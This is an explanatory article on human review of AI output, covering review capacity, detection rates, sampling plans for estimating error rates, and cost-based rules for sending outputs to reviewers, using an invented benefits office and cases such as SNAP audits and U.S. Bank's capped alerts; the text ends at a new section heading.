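# Human review of AI output: how much to check, what to escalate, and who covers when the reviewer is away

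## What reviewing AI output involves

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system produces and then accepts it, changes it or stops it. The output may be a draft letter, a software change, a decision on a benefits claim, or an action that a program will take if approved. Organisations use review because AI systems make mistakes and because somebody has to answer for the result. In some fields the law also requires it.

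A reviewer needs the skill to recognise a fault, the information to check for one and, just as importantly, the authority to correct it. Authority is easy to overlook. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, gives an example. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group whose members could look at the outputs, but they could not usefully review them because they had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

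*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Its running example is a radiologist who notices a wrong finding from an AI tool, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and corrects the report. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), which covers review in places such as patent offices and courts, divides the reviewer's time into three parts. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement is on the page, since a fact needs a different test from an inference or a calculation. The reviewer then judges the statement and finally responds, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. Estimates of review time that cover only the reading will be too low.

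### Before release, after release, and on a trigger

Under approval before release, an output has no effect until a reviewer approves it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes this step for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The action pauses, the reviewer sees the context, the system records the decision, and work resumes accordingly. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate. They contrast it with a switch, where the output goes ahead by default but a person can step in to prevent it, for instance during a short veto window. If no reviewer is available, output is therefore held under a gate but released under a switch.

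For Baum and Laux, a review comes before release if the reviewer can intervene before the output takes effect. Elapsed time does not settle this, so an office that holds the day's letters and posts them after an evening check still has approval before release.

Review after release deals with outputs that have already taken effect. In the setting of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. The student has already received any wrong answer by then, but the tutors can correct the harm, improve later answers, and learn how often the system goes wrong. They can estimate the error rate fairly from a random sample of outputs, but not from complaints.

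An exception trigger is a rule or score that sends a particular output to a reviewer. It doesn't determine whether the review happens before or after release. Some triggers are fixed in advance, while others respond to events. *Agent-Native Applications*, for example, mentions unusual behaviour and accumulating cost as reasons for the coordinating software to call in a person.

The American food-assistance programme SNAP combines all of these. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a version in which an experienced member of staff double-checks a case before the state pays any benefit. This prevents some wrong payments, but no state has the staff to do it thoroughly for every case, so the National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy* advises states to pick cases by risk flags. Separately, the state's SNAP administrators draw a random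 sample of households each month, and state auditors review those files and interview the recipients again. The federal government uses these audits to estimate each state's payment error rate.

### An office with 2,000 letters a day

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses an invented benefits office where an AI system drafts decision letters. Triggers send some letters to a reviewer for approval before release, and the rest go straight out. All the numbers are invented too, and a real office would have to measure its own.

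| Quantity | Invented value | How a real office could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted | 2,000 in an eight-hour day | Count them |
| Error rate | 2%, or 40 faulty letters a day | Check a random sample thoroughly |
| Exception rate, the share of letters that triggers flag | 6%, or 120 a day | Count them |
| Faulty letters among those flagged | 28 of the 40 | Check random samples of flagged and unflagged letters |
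| Review time | 12 minutes on average | Time whole reviews, corrections included |
| Detection rate, the share of faulty letters put before reviewers that they notice | 80% | Place known faults in the queue and count how many the reviewers notice |

The triggers are fairly good. A flagged letter has a 23% chance of being faulty, against 0.6% for an unflagged one. But 92 of the 120 flagged letters are sound, and reviewers spend more than 18 of their combined 24 hours a day on them.

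### The capacity condition

Those 24 hours are what 120 reviews of 12 minutes add up to, and the office either has them or it doesn't. Naito writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. C is the office's review capacity. In the example it has to be at least 24 hours a day, which is three people doing nothing else for a full shift. Reviewing all 2,000 letters would take 400 hours, or fifty people. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, arrive at much the same condition for software, where they compare the rate at which AI agents produce changes needing approval with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them.

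Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It is almost certainly true as accounting, but its weakness is the phrase "at the required depth". Depth is a choice, so an office under pressure can always satisfy the condition by requiring less of each review. The SNAP figures give an idea of how much time this can save. In a state case study that Chohlas-Wood draws on, experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes per case when they checked only income, and about 7.5 minutes when they also looked at other parts of the case.

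AI tools make the condition harder to meet because they raise V with little effort. Tate and Yang, in *Like drinking from a firehose*, report hearing from practitioners that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert who has to approve it then spends hours reading and rewriting. By their account, the reviewer's share of the total effort has gone from about 20% to more than 80%. They also say that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". These are impressions from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so the percentages are rough.

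Suppose the invented office has 16 reviewer hours a day instead of 24. It can keep spending 12 minutes on each letter and review 80 of the 120 flagged letters, but the other 40 will go out unread or wait until the next day, when another 120 arrive. Or it can review all 120 at 8 minutes each.

If the office picks the 80 letters at random, they will include about 19 of the 28 faulty ones, and reviewers will notice about 15. The result for 8-minute reviews depends on how detection changes with time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a curve from search theory in which the chance of finding a fault within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault. An 80% detection rate at 12 minutes implies a κ of about 7.5 minutes. The rate at 8 minutes is then 66%, so reviewers notice about 18 faults. On this curve, thin review catches more faults than partial review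 because reviewers find the most in the early minutes.

Romanchuk and Bondar would expect a worse result. They argue that below some minimum time, a reviewer can no longer reconstruct what an output does or how it might fail, and approval becomes a ritual that relies on substitutes such as passed automatic tests. If 8 minutes was below that minimum, the office would have done far better to review 80 letters properly. They don't measure where the minimum lies, and Lijo's curve is also a modelling assumption. The time needed probably depends on the fault. A reviewer may spot a wrong sum in the first minute but not notice a misreading of the applicant's circumstances until they have read the whole file. Naito's only field evidence on this point is from patent offices, where examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, of lower average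 validity.

### A completed review is not a caught error

On the thin-review day, the office's log still lists all 120 flagged letters as reviewed and doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the same problem in software approvals, where the system stores the same approval whether the reviewer studied the change or only glanced at the test results. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. A count of signatures includes both kinds.

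The difference between them is the detection rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person has to pick out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer either notices or misses the fault in a faulty output, and either passes a sound output or raises a false alarm. The detection rate covers only the faulty outputs, so it doesn't measure false alarms, which also do damage when a reviewer "corrects" a letter that was right. The example of the invented office leaves out that damage and assumes that reviewers fix every fault they notice.

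On a normal day, with 24 reviewer hours, the triggers send reviewers 28 faulty letters. Reviewers notice the faults in 80% of them, or about 22, and approve the other 6. Another 12 faulty letters don't set off a trigger and go out unread, so the office sends out about 18 faulty letters a day. The office has a 56% chance of stopping any given fault, rather than 80%, because the triggers miss 30% of faults. Better reviewers could stop at most 6 more faulty letters a day, because they never see the other 12.

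Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP misses errors at the same two points. It assumes that an AI system flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Even with enough staff to check every flag, reviewers would correct only 64% of the visible errors. The AI system can't flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as pay from a job the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood says that whether AI can reliably find SNAP errors remains an open question.

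Counting the errors that reviewers find does not solve the problem, because the count also falls when reviewers miss more of them. Naito points out that if V is the volume of output, p the error rate and d the detection rate, an institution observes only V × p × d errors, while V × p × (1 − d) pass unseen. A manager who saw the daily count drop from 22 to 18 might well congratulate the people who run the drafting system, even though the letters had as many errors as before and the reviewers were tired or rushed.

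An office needs seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the review queue to see whether anyone notices them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends them as a test of human oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses the catch rate on such faults as a sign of a reviewer's competence. It also adds a cruder check that takes no extra work. If a system has a known error rate above zero and its operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing. Seeded errors can only test for the kinds of fault the office has thought of.

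### When a review is worth its cost

Noticing a fault is worth something only in proportion to the harm it would have done. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out the comparison for a single item. Accepting the item unreviewed costs, on average, the chance that it is wrong times the loss from an error. Reviewing it costs the reviewer's time plus the loss from whatever errors remain afterwards. If a reviewer fixes a share d of the faults and adds none, review is the cheaper course when

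c < p × d × H

where c is the cost of the review, p the chance that the item is faulty, and H the harm from one error in the same units as c.

For a flagged letter in the invented office, review takes 12 minutes (c), the chance of a fault is 23% (p) and the chance that the reviewer catches it is 80% (d). Review is worthwhile if a faulty letter would take more than about 64 minutes to put right, counting everybody's time and any harm to the applicant. For a letter picked at random, p is 2% and the threshold rises to 750 minutes, or twelve and a half hours. A detection rate of 40% would double both thresholds. According to the paper, a fuller model may need to allow for differences in skill between reviewers, for delay, and for errors that reviewers introduce.

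Whether the AI system is worth having under full review is a separate question. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, the answer depends on the cost of checking an output relative to producing one. A tool that copies fields out of documents can be worth having even if a person checks everything, because checking a field is much quicker than extracting it. Where checking takes nearly as long as deciding, the saving disappears. If the staff of the invented office could write a decision letter themselves in 12 minutes, a machine draft that took 12 minutes to review would save them no time.

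## How many outputs to check

The triggers in the invented office leave 1,880 letters a day unflagged, and 12 of those are faulty. Suppose the office also reviews a random sample of 40 unflagged letters a day, or 200 in a five-day week. At 12 minutes a letter, the sample adds 8 reviewer hours a day to the 24 spent on flagged letters.

Whether 40 is enough depends on whether the office wants to catch faulty letters, estimate how common they are, or find out if the rate has gone above some limit.

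The number of faults reviewers catch depends on the share of letters they read. Forty letters a day is about 2% of the unflagged ones, so reviewers who detect 80% of the faulty letters they read will catch roughly one of the 60 faulty unflagged letters in a week. To catch half of them, they would have to read 1,175 letters a day.

For estimating a rate, what counts is the number of letters and hardly at all the share. If the true rate is p and the office wants to be within a margin m of it 95% of the time, it needs about

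n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

reviews. To know the office's 0.64% to within half its own size takes about 2,400 reviews, or twelve weeks of sampling, even if reviewers never make a mistake. After a single week the margin is about 1.1 percentage points, which is wider than the rate itself.

A rule such as "check 10%" serves none of these purposes well. In the invented office it means checking 188 unflagged letters a day, which takes nearly 38 reviewer hours and catches about one of the day's 12 faults. A small branch that sends 50 letters a day would check five and learn almost nothing. *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, gives a factory example in which an inspector checks 10% of each batch and rejects the batch if any of those items is defective. When 4% of the items are defective, a batch of 50 passes 81% of the time and a batch of 1,000 passes less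 than 2% of the time. A fixed sample of 20 gives nearly the same protection for a batch of 200 as for a batch of 1,000.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of letters is faulty, each letter in a random sample is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one faulty letter is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 200 letters at the office's rate, that is 72%.

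The same expression gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample has no faults. At the 95% confidence level, the limit is the rate p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After finding no faults in 200 letters, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, which is more than twice the actual rate.

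That assumes reviewers notice every fault. If they detect a fraction d of faults, each review finds a fault with probability p × d rather than p, so the limit becomes 3/(n × d). At 80% detection, a clean week puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 1.9%. Missed faults also make clean weeks more common. At a fault rate of 12 in 1,880 letters, reviewers find nothing in about 36% of weeks, even though about 60 faulty letters go out in each of those weeks.

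Rare faults take far larger samples to find. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when the rate is 0.1%, the office needs to review about 3,700 letters (3/(0.001 × 0.8)). That takes roughly 750 reviewer hours, or almost 19 weeks at 40 letters a day.

Finding one fault in those 3,700 letters does not prove that the rate has reached 0.1%. If the true rate were half that, reviewers would still find at least one fault 78% of the time. An office that raised an alarm at the first fault would mostly be reacting to chance. An office enforcing a limit has to decide in advance how many faults it will tolerate in a sample of a given size.

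### Correcting for false alarms

Reviewers also mark sound letters as faulty. If they do this to a share f of the sound letters, the share they mark overall is r = p × d + (1 − p) × f. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' output, and estimates d and f from items that people have also graded. An office can estimate d and f for its reviewers from letters whose status it already knows.

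Suppose the office's reviewers wrongly mark 1% of sound letters as faulty. On average they will mark about 1.5% of the unflagged sample, or three letters a week, and two of the three will be sound. The correction recovers the 0.64% rate only if the office knows f very precisely. If it believed f to be 1.5%, it would conclude that there were hardly any faults. Even with the correct f, the formula would give a negative rate in a week when reviewers marked just one letter.

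The correction matters most for rare faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge correctly classified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. At those rates, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the formula indiscriminately, because the variance of the result grows with 1/(d − f)². A grader with a d − f of 0.4 needs about four times as many items as one with 0.8 for the same precision.

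When faults are rare, removing the false alarms is probably better than correcting for them. The office's sample produces about three marked letters a week, and a second reviewer could check all of them in well under an hour.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have long had standard rules for how many faults to tolerate. In acceptance sampling, the buyer and supplier first agree on an acceptable quality limit (AQL), the highest average share of defective items they consider tolerable. An inspector then draws n items at random from a lot (a batch made under uniform conditions) and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective.

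Each choice of n and c has an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of accepting a lot against its true defect rate. The curve shows the supplier's risk of having a good lot rejected and the buyer's risk of accepting a bad one. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, people usually set the supplier's risk at 5% and the buyer's at 10%.

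For a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%, the standard tables set a sample of 125 and allow up to 5 defective items. The invented office could treat a day's unflagged letters as one such lot. On a bad day, when 5% of the letters are faulty (94 instead of 12), the lot would still pass 40% of the time, or 62% if reviewers notice only 80% of faults. Checking the sample would also take 25 reviewer hours, more than the office spends on all its flagged letters. A two-stage plan can take less time. Reviewers read 80 letters, accept the lot if they find no more than 2 faults, and read another 80 only if the result is unclear.

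If a lot fails, the usual remedy is to inspect every remaining item, which for the office means 1,755 letters and about 351 reviewer hours. The office would also have to hold all the day's letters until it had checked the sample, because once they are posted it can only send corrections and apologies.

Rejecting lots achieves little when every lot is about equally bad. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a steady process in which 4% of items are defective. The inspector checks 5 items from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any of them is defective. This plan rejects 18.5% of lots, yet the lots it accepts are still 3.6% defective. Acceptance sampling is useful when quality varies from lot to lot.

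The international standard for these plans is ISO 2859-1. Its rules change the amount of inspection according to recent results, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows them in a chart. The sample sizes below come from *Attribute Sampling Plans* and are for lots the size of the office's at an AQL of 1.5%.

| Inspection | Items in sample | Defects allowed | When to change |
|---|---|---|---|
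| Normal | 125 | 5 | To tightened, when 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail; to reduced, when the switching score reaches 30 |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | To normal, after 5 passes in a row; stop sampling altogether after 5 failures |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | To normal, after 1 failure |

Under this plan, a lot adds 3 to the switching score if it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL. Otherwise, the score resets to zero. The sample therefore gets smaller after ten good days in a row. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports that the latest edition adds another step, skip-lot inspection, which accepts some lots without inspection if the supplier has a consistently good record.

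### Do its assumptions hold for AI output?

Acceptance sampling can be used even when the outputs are letters. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, and Vandenbemden notes that a "supplier" can be another part of the same organisation. tianpan.co's blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposes using the method for AI agents, with a separate lot for each workflow and a separate AQL for each kind of output. It suggests an AQL of 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. The 0.1% limit looks hard to enforce, because finding even one fault at that rate takes about 3,700 reviews.

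AI errors tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' remaining failures on tests they nearly always pass were concentrated among particular kinds of input. A simple random sample of a day's letters still gives an unbiased estimate of that day's error rate. If all 12 of the office's faults were in 60 letters to one type of household, a letter drawn at random would still have a 0.64% chance of being faulty. But the average would not show that one in five of those households got a wrong letter, and the daily sample would contain only about one of their letters.

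Clustering reduces precision more when an office samples for convenience, for example by pulling runs of consecutive letters. The effective sample size is the number of letters divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the length of a run and ρ is the correlation between letters in the same run. With runs of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 200 letters give about as much information as 71 independent ones.

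Model updates are a more serious problem. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and says to apply it separately where processes differ. A new model is a new process, and arguably so is a new prompt or a change in the benefit rules. The ten good days that qualified the office for reduced inspection are evidence about the old model, so after an update the office should return to normal inspection with a switching score of zero.

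Model updates also limit what an office can learn by sampling. If the supplier changes the model every 13 weeks, an office that reviews 40 outputs a day gets 2,600 reviews per version. Even if reviewers found no faults in that time, the office could only claim an error rate below 0.14%, and the supplier would be about to replace that version.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that returned lots cost a supplier money, which gives the supplier a reason to improve. But when the office rejects a day's letters, its own reviewers do the extra work, and the company that sells the drafting system pays nothing for it unless the contract requires it to.

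The arithmetic of acceptance sampling applies to AI output, and so does tightening inspection after bad results. Relaxing inspection after good results is riskier, because past results can suddenly stop being a reliable guide to new output.

### Stratified samples

On an average day, the office's reviewers already read 120 flagged letters, 28 of them faulty, and 40 random unflagged letters with about 0.25 faults among them. Leaving missed faults aside, pooling all 160 would give an error rate of 18%, while the true rate is 2%.

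The remedy is to estimate the rate in each group, or stratum, separately and weight it by the group's share of the output. For the office, that gives 6% × 23.3% + 94% × 0.64% = 2%. Equivalently, each reviewed letter counts for the number of letters it represents, so every flagged letter counts once and every sampled unflagged letter counts 47 times.

*ES-Trace* (2026) used this method to check an AI grader that assessed how openly the makers of code-generating models disclose their sources. People graded 230 items, drawn unevenly across document types and AI scores, and the researchers weighted each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. After weighting, the AI grader gave exactly the same grade as the human 76% of the time. On 80 items that two people graded independently, the two agreed 79% of the time, so human grades are also an imperfect measure of the truth.

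An office can also form strata from an automated score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of using such scores on three collections of human preferences and on the output of 19 question-answering systems. As a starting point, they recommend sorting the outputs into bands by score, sampling each band in proportion to its size, and taking the weighted average of the human grades. With ten bands, adding the best statistical correction they tried reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

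Rare faults are a harder case. Suppose a score picks out 380 of the 1,880 unflagged letters, and these contain 9 of the 12 faults. If the office samples these 380 and the rest in proportion to their numbers, its weekly sample of 200 estimates the fault rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 202. If it takes nearly half the sample from the 380, the estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 288.

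Liu and colleagues found that uneven sampling can increase the error when human grades vary among outputs with confident scores, because those bands then get too few reviews. In the office, each letter from the safer band would stand for about 70 others, so a single unexpected fault there would change the estimate a lot. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty: the best strata would separate faulty outputs from sound ones, but nobody can do that before knowing which are which.

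### Combining automated and human grades

An AI grader can read every letter, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct it. The grader marks all the letters, reviewers check a random sample, and the office computes

estimate = AI rate on all letters + (human rate on the sample − AI rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader marks 3% of the week's 9,400 unflagged letters as faulty. In the sample of 200, it marks 2.5% as faulty, while the reviewers find faults in 0.5%. The grader overstated the rate in the sample by 2 points, so we subtract 2 points from 3% and estimate that 1% of the week's unflagged letters are faulty. If the sample is random and the human grades are right, this estimate is correct on average, even if the grader is poor.

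An estimate that uses the grader can still be less precise than one from human review alone. With the plain formula, the grader helps only if its verdicts differ from the reviewers' on fewer letters than the reviewers find faulty. For example, a grader that detects 80% of faults and wrongly marks 2.5% of sound letters differs from a perfect reviewer on 2.6% of letters, four times the fault rate. The office would then need about four times as many human reviews to match the precision of human review alone.

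*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPI++, a refinement that adjusts how much weight the AI grades get. At the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between human and AI grades. For the grader above, this makes 200 human reviews about as informative as 230 without AI grades. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, so such a grader could cut the variance by at most about 3%.

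Lee and colleagues ask when using an AI grader with a Rogan–Gladen correction beats spending the same human effort on direct review. The required accuracy is lowest when about half the outputs are correct, but even then the grader must be right on more than 85% of both correct and incorrect outputs. None of the seven graders they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. At the office's 0.64% fault rate, the grader would have to be right on about 99.4% of both sound and faulty letters.

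*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for these methods and reports a more favourable case study on AI agents, in which the methods gave the same precision with substantially fewer human grades. Such savings seem plausible where failures are common and easy for a grader to recognise. For an office that wants to measure rare faults in its letters, an AI grader is probably more useful for choosing which letters people should read.

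Reusing old human grades can also make the estimated error rate wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the prediction-powered estimate becomes biased if the error rate has changed since people graded the calibration set, even if the grader behaves as before. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased in that case, but it becomes biased if the new model makes kinds of mistakes that the grader is worse at noticing. Having people grade new outputs after each model update avoids both problems.

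### Rare and severe errors

Some faults are so harmful that even a few a year are too many. Suppose one letter in 100,000 wrongly demands that an applicant repay years of benefits. The office sends about 500,000 letters a year, so about five of them would make this demand. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that when a model is used at large scale, even an improbable output can become certain to occur eventually.

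Random sampling is nearly useless for finding such letters. Reviewers would have to read about 375,000 letters to have a 95% chance of finding one. The office's sample of 40 a day gives them about an 8% chance of finding one in a year, and by then the applicant would already have received it.

Researchers have developed more efficient ways to estimate such probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates down to a few in 100,000 for code-writing models, in cases where direct sampling with the same number of checks mostly found no failures. In the tests on longer pieces of code, the researchers could run each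 piece to see whether it failed. A benefits office has no automatic test for a wrongful demand, and even a good estimate of the failure rate does not stop the next wrongful letter from going out.

Only approval before release can do that, and the reviewer time it takes depends on how narrowly the office can identify the letters at risk. A review is worthwhile when c < p × d × H, so a 12-minute check of every letter is justified only if one wrongful demand does harm equivalent to 25,000 hours of work. But this fault can occur only in letters that demand repayment. If those are 1% of the output, or 20 letters a day, the chance of the fault in each is one in 1,000 and the threshold falls to 250 hours. Checking all of them takes 4 reviewer hours a day. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults, the office would still send out about one wrongful demand a year.

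## Which outputs to send to a person

The rule that sends every repayment demand to a reviewer is a fixed rule, the simplest kind of exception trigger. Fixed rules select outputs by amount, subject, or whether the action is reversible. They don't rely on the AI system to detect its own mistakes, and staff can predict what they will flag. But they don't account for how likely a fault is, so most of the outputs they flag are sound. They also miss harm that builds up slowly. A rule for payments above £5,000 would not flag an award that is £50 a week too low, though the applicant would lose £26,000 over ten years.

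### Low confidence

Another option is to have the AI system rate its confidence in each output and send the low-rated ones to a person. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right only 79% of the time. They were more overconfident on harder questions, so a fixed cut-off is least reliable on the hard cases that most need a reviewer.

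An office can correct for overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this for multiple-choice questions. The method uses questions with known answers to convert each stated score into an estimated chance of being right, and refers a question to a person when the estimate falls below a threshold.

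The correction only helps if the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely independent of accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence either did not predict correctness or was higher for wrong answers in five of six frontier models, although this was on one narrow task. With a model like that, every letter would get about the same corrected score, and the trigger would do no better than picking letters at random. An office can test this by comparing the scores of letters later found faulty with those of sound ones.

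Models were also less confident in an answer when it came from the user than when it was their own, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Presenting a model's draft to it as someone else's work might therefore give a more useful confidence score.

### Other triggers

A separate model can give each output a risk score. It can learn from past errors, but will therefore tend to miss new kinds. For *FiFAR*, a dataset for research on fraud review, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on synthetic bank account applications. With the threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate applications, it flagged 57.9% of the fraudulent ones, so the other 42% would have gone through without a person seeing them. Researchers have also tested risk scores in breast screening trials with real patients.

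Disagreement between two systems exposes mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose the invented office has a second system decide every case, and it also gets 2% of them wrong. If the two never made the same mistake, they would disagree on all 40 faulty letters a day. If they shared half their mistakes, they would agree on 20 of those letters, which would then go out. Two models from the same supplier, or models working from the same incomplete file, probably make many of the same mistakes.

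*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous cases. A case can be ambiguous because the file lacks a fact that would settle it, and more training data may not help. An input is novel if it differs too much from the data the model was trained on. A novelty trigger can compare the input with earlier ones before the system drafts anything, but it will usually miss ambiguous cases because they can look ordinary.

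Complaints and appeals can reveal faults that no software could find, since applicants know things about their lives that are not in the file. But complaints arrive after the letter has gone out, and few people report being overpaid. Applicants who don't realise the letter is wrong, or don't know how to challenge it, won't complain.

### The cost-based threshold

If a trigger gives each output a chance p of being faulty, the office still has to decide how high p must be before a person looks. The answer follows from the earlier condition for a worthwhile review, c < p × d × H. The office should refer an output when

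p > c / (d × H)

If reviewers correct every fault, d is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule, published by C. K. Chow in 1970, under which a case goes to a reviewer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any kind of loss, so it also covers decisions that can be wrong to different degrees.

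Suppose a faulty letter in the invented office does harm equivalent to 5 hours (300 minutes) of work. If a review takes 12 minutes and catches 80% of faults, the threshold for review is a 5% chance of a fault, or 12/(0.8 × 300). Some cases take more effort to review than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. A letter with a thick file that takes 40 minutes to check would need about a 17% chance of a fault to be worth reviewing.

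Chow's rule requires knowing only whether an answer's chance of being right is above a threshold, not the exact chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no decision where review counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The system should decide alone if one answer has more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

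Errors in the confidence estimate matter when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. With a 5% error threshold, the office would send out a letter with 96% stated confidence unread. If the letter's true chance of being right were 87%, a review would have been worth 2.6 times what it cost.

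### When capacity sets the threshold

Many offices instead start from the reviewer hours they have and set the trigger to fill them. This can be a sensible way to use limited time. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy ranks cases by expected loss and refers those above a cut-off, whether the aim is to minimise total cost, to keep the error rate among unreviewed cases below a limit, or to do as well as possible with a fixed number of reviews. The cut-off depends on the cost of review under Chow's rule, but on what else arrives that day when the number of reviews is fixed.

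Suppose the office uses a cost-based threshold and flags every letter with more than a 5% chance of a fault. That comes to 120 letters a day, which happens to fill the 24 reviewer hours. Then the benefit rules change, drafting becomes harder, and 240 letters a day exceed the threshold. The queue would double, and the office would have to find more reviewers, delay letters, or openly accept more risk.

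If the trigger picked the riskiest 120 letters, nobody would notice a problem, because reviewers would still read 120 letters and every flagged letter would still be logged as reviewed. But the cut-off would have risen, say to 15%, and another 120 letters that deserved a review would go out unread without anyone having decided that they should. For the riskiest of these, a 12-minute review would prevent 36 minutes of harm on average (0.15 × 0.8 × 300).

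From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank similarly capped the number of money-laundering alerts its monitoring software produced, which let it employ fewer investigators, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank had only 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee noted that the number of alerts investigated depended "solely on staffing levels".

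The bank had good evidence that the caps were too low. Its investigators regularly checked samples of alerts from just below the cut-off, and in November 2011 staff concluded that an average of 50% of these had led to a suspicious activity report over the past year. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 instead. The chief compliance officer later removed references to the caps from a draft presentation for the chief executive. The bank eventually reviewed the activity that the suppressed alerts would have covered, mostly for six-month periods, and filed 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million.

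FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty for this and other failures. In a separate case, FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

An office with a fixed review capacity can at least record each day how likely a fault must be before an output goes to a reviewer. If that threshold rises, the office is accepting more risk, even if the queue has not grown.

### Learning to defer

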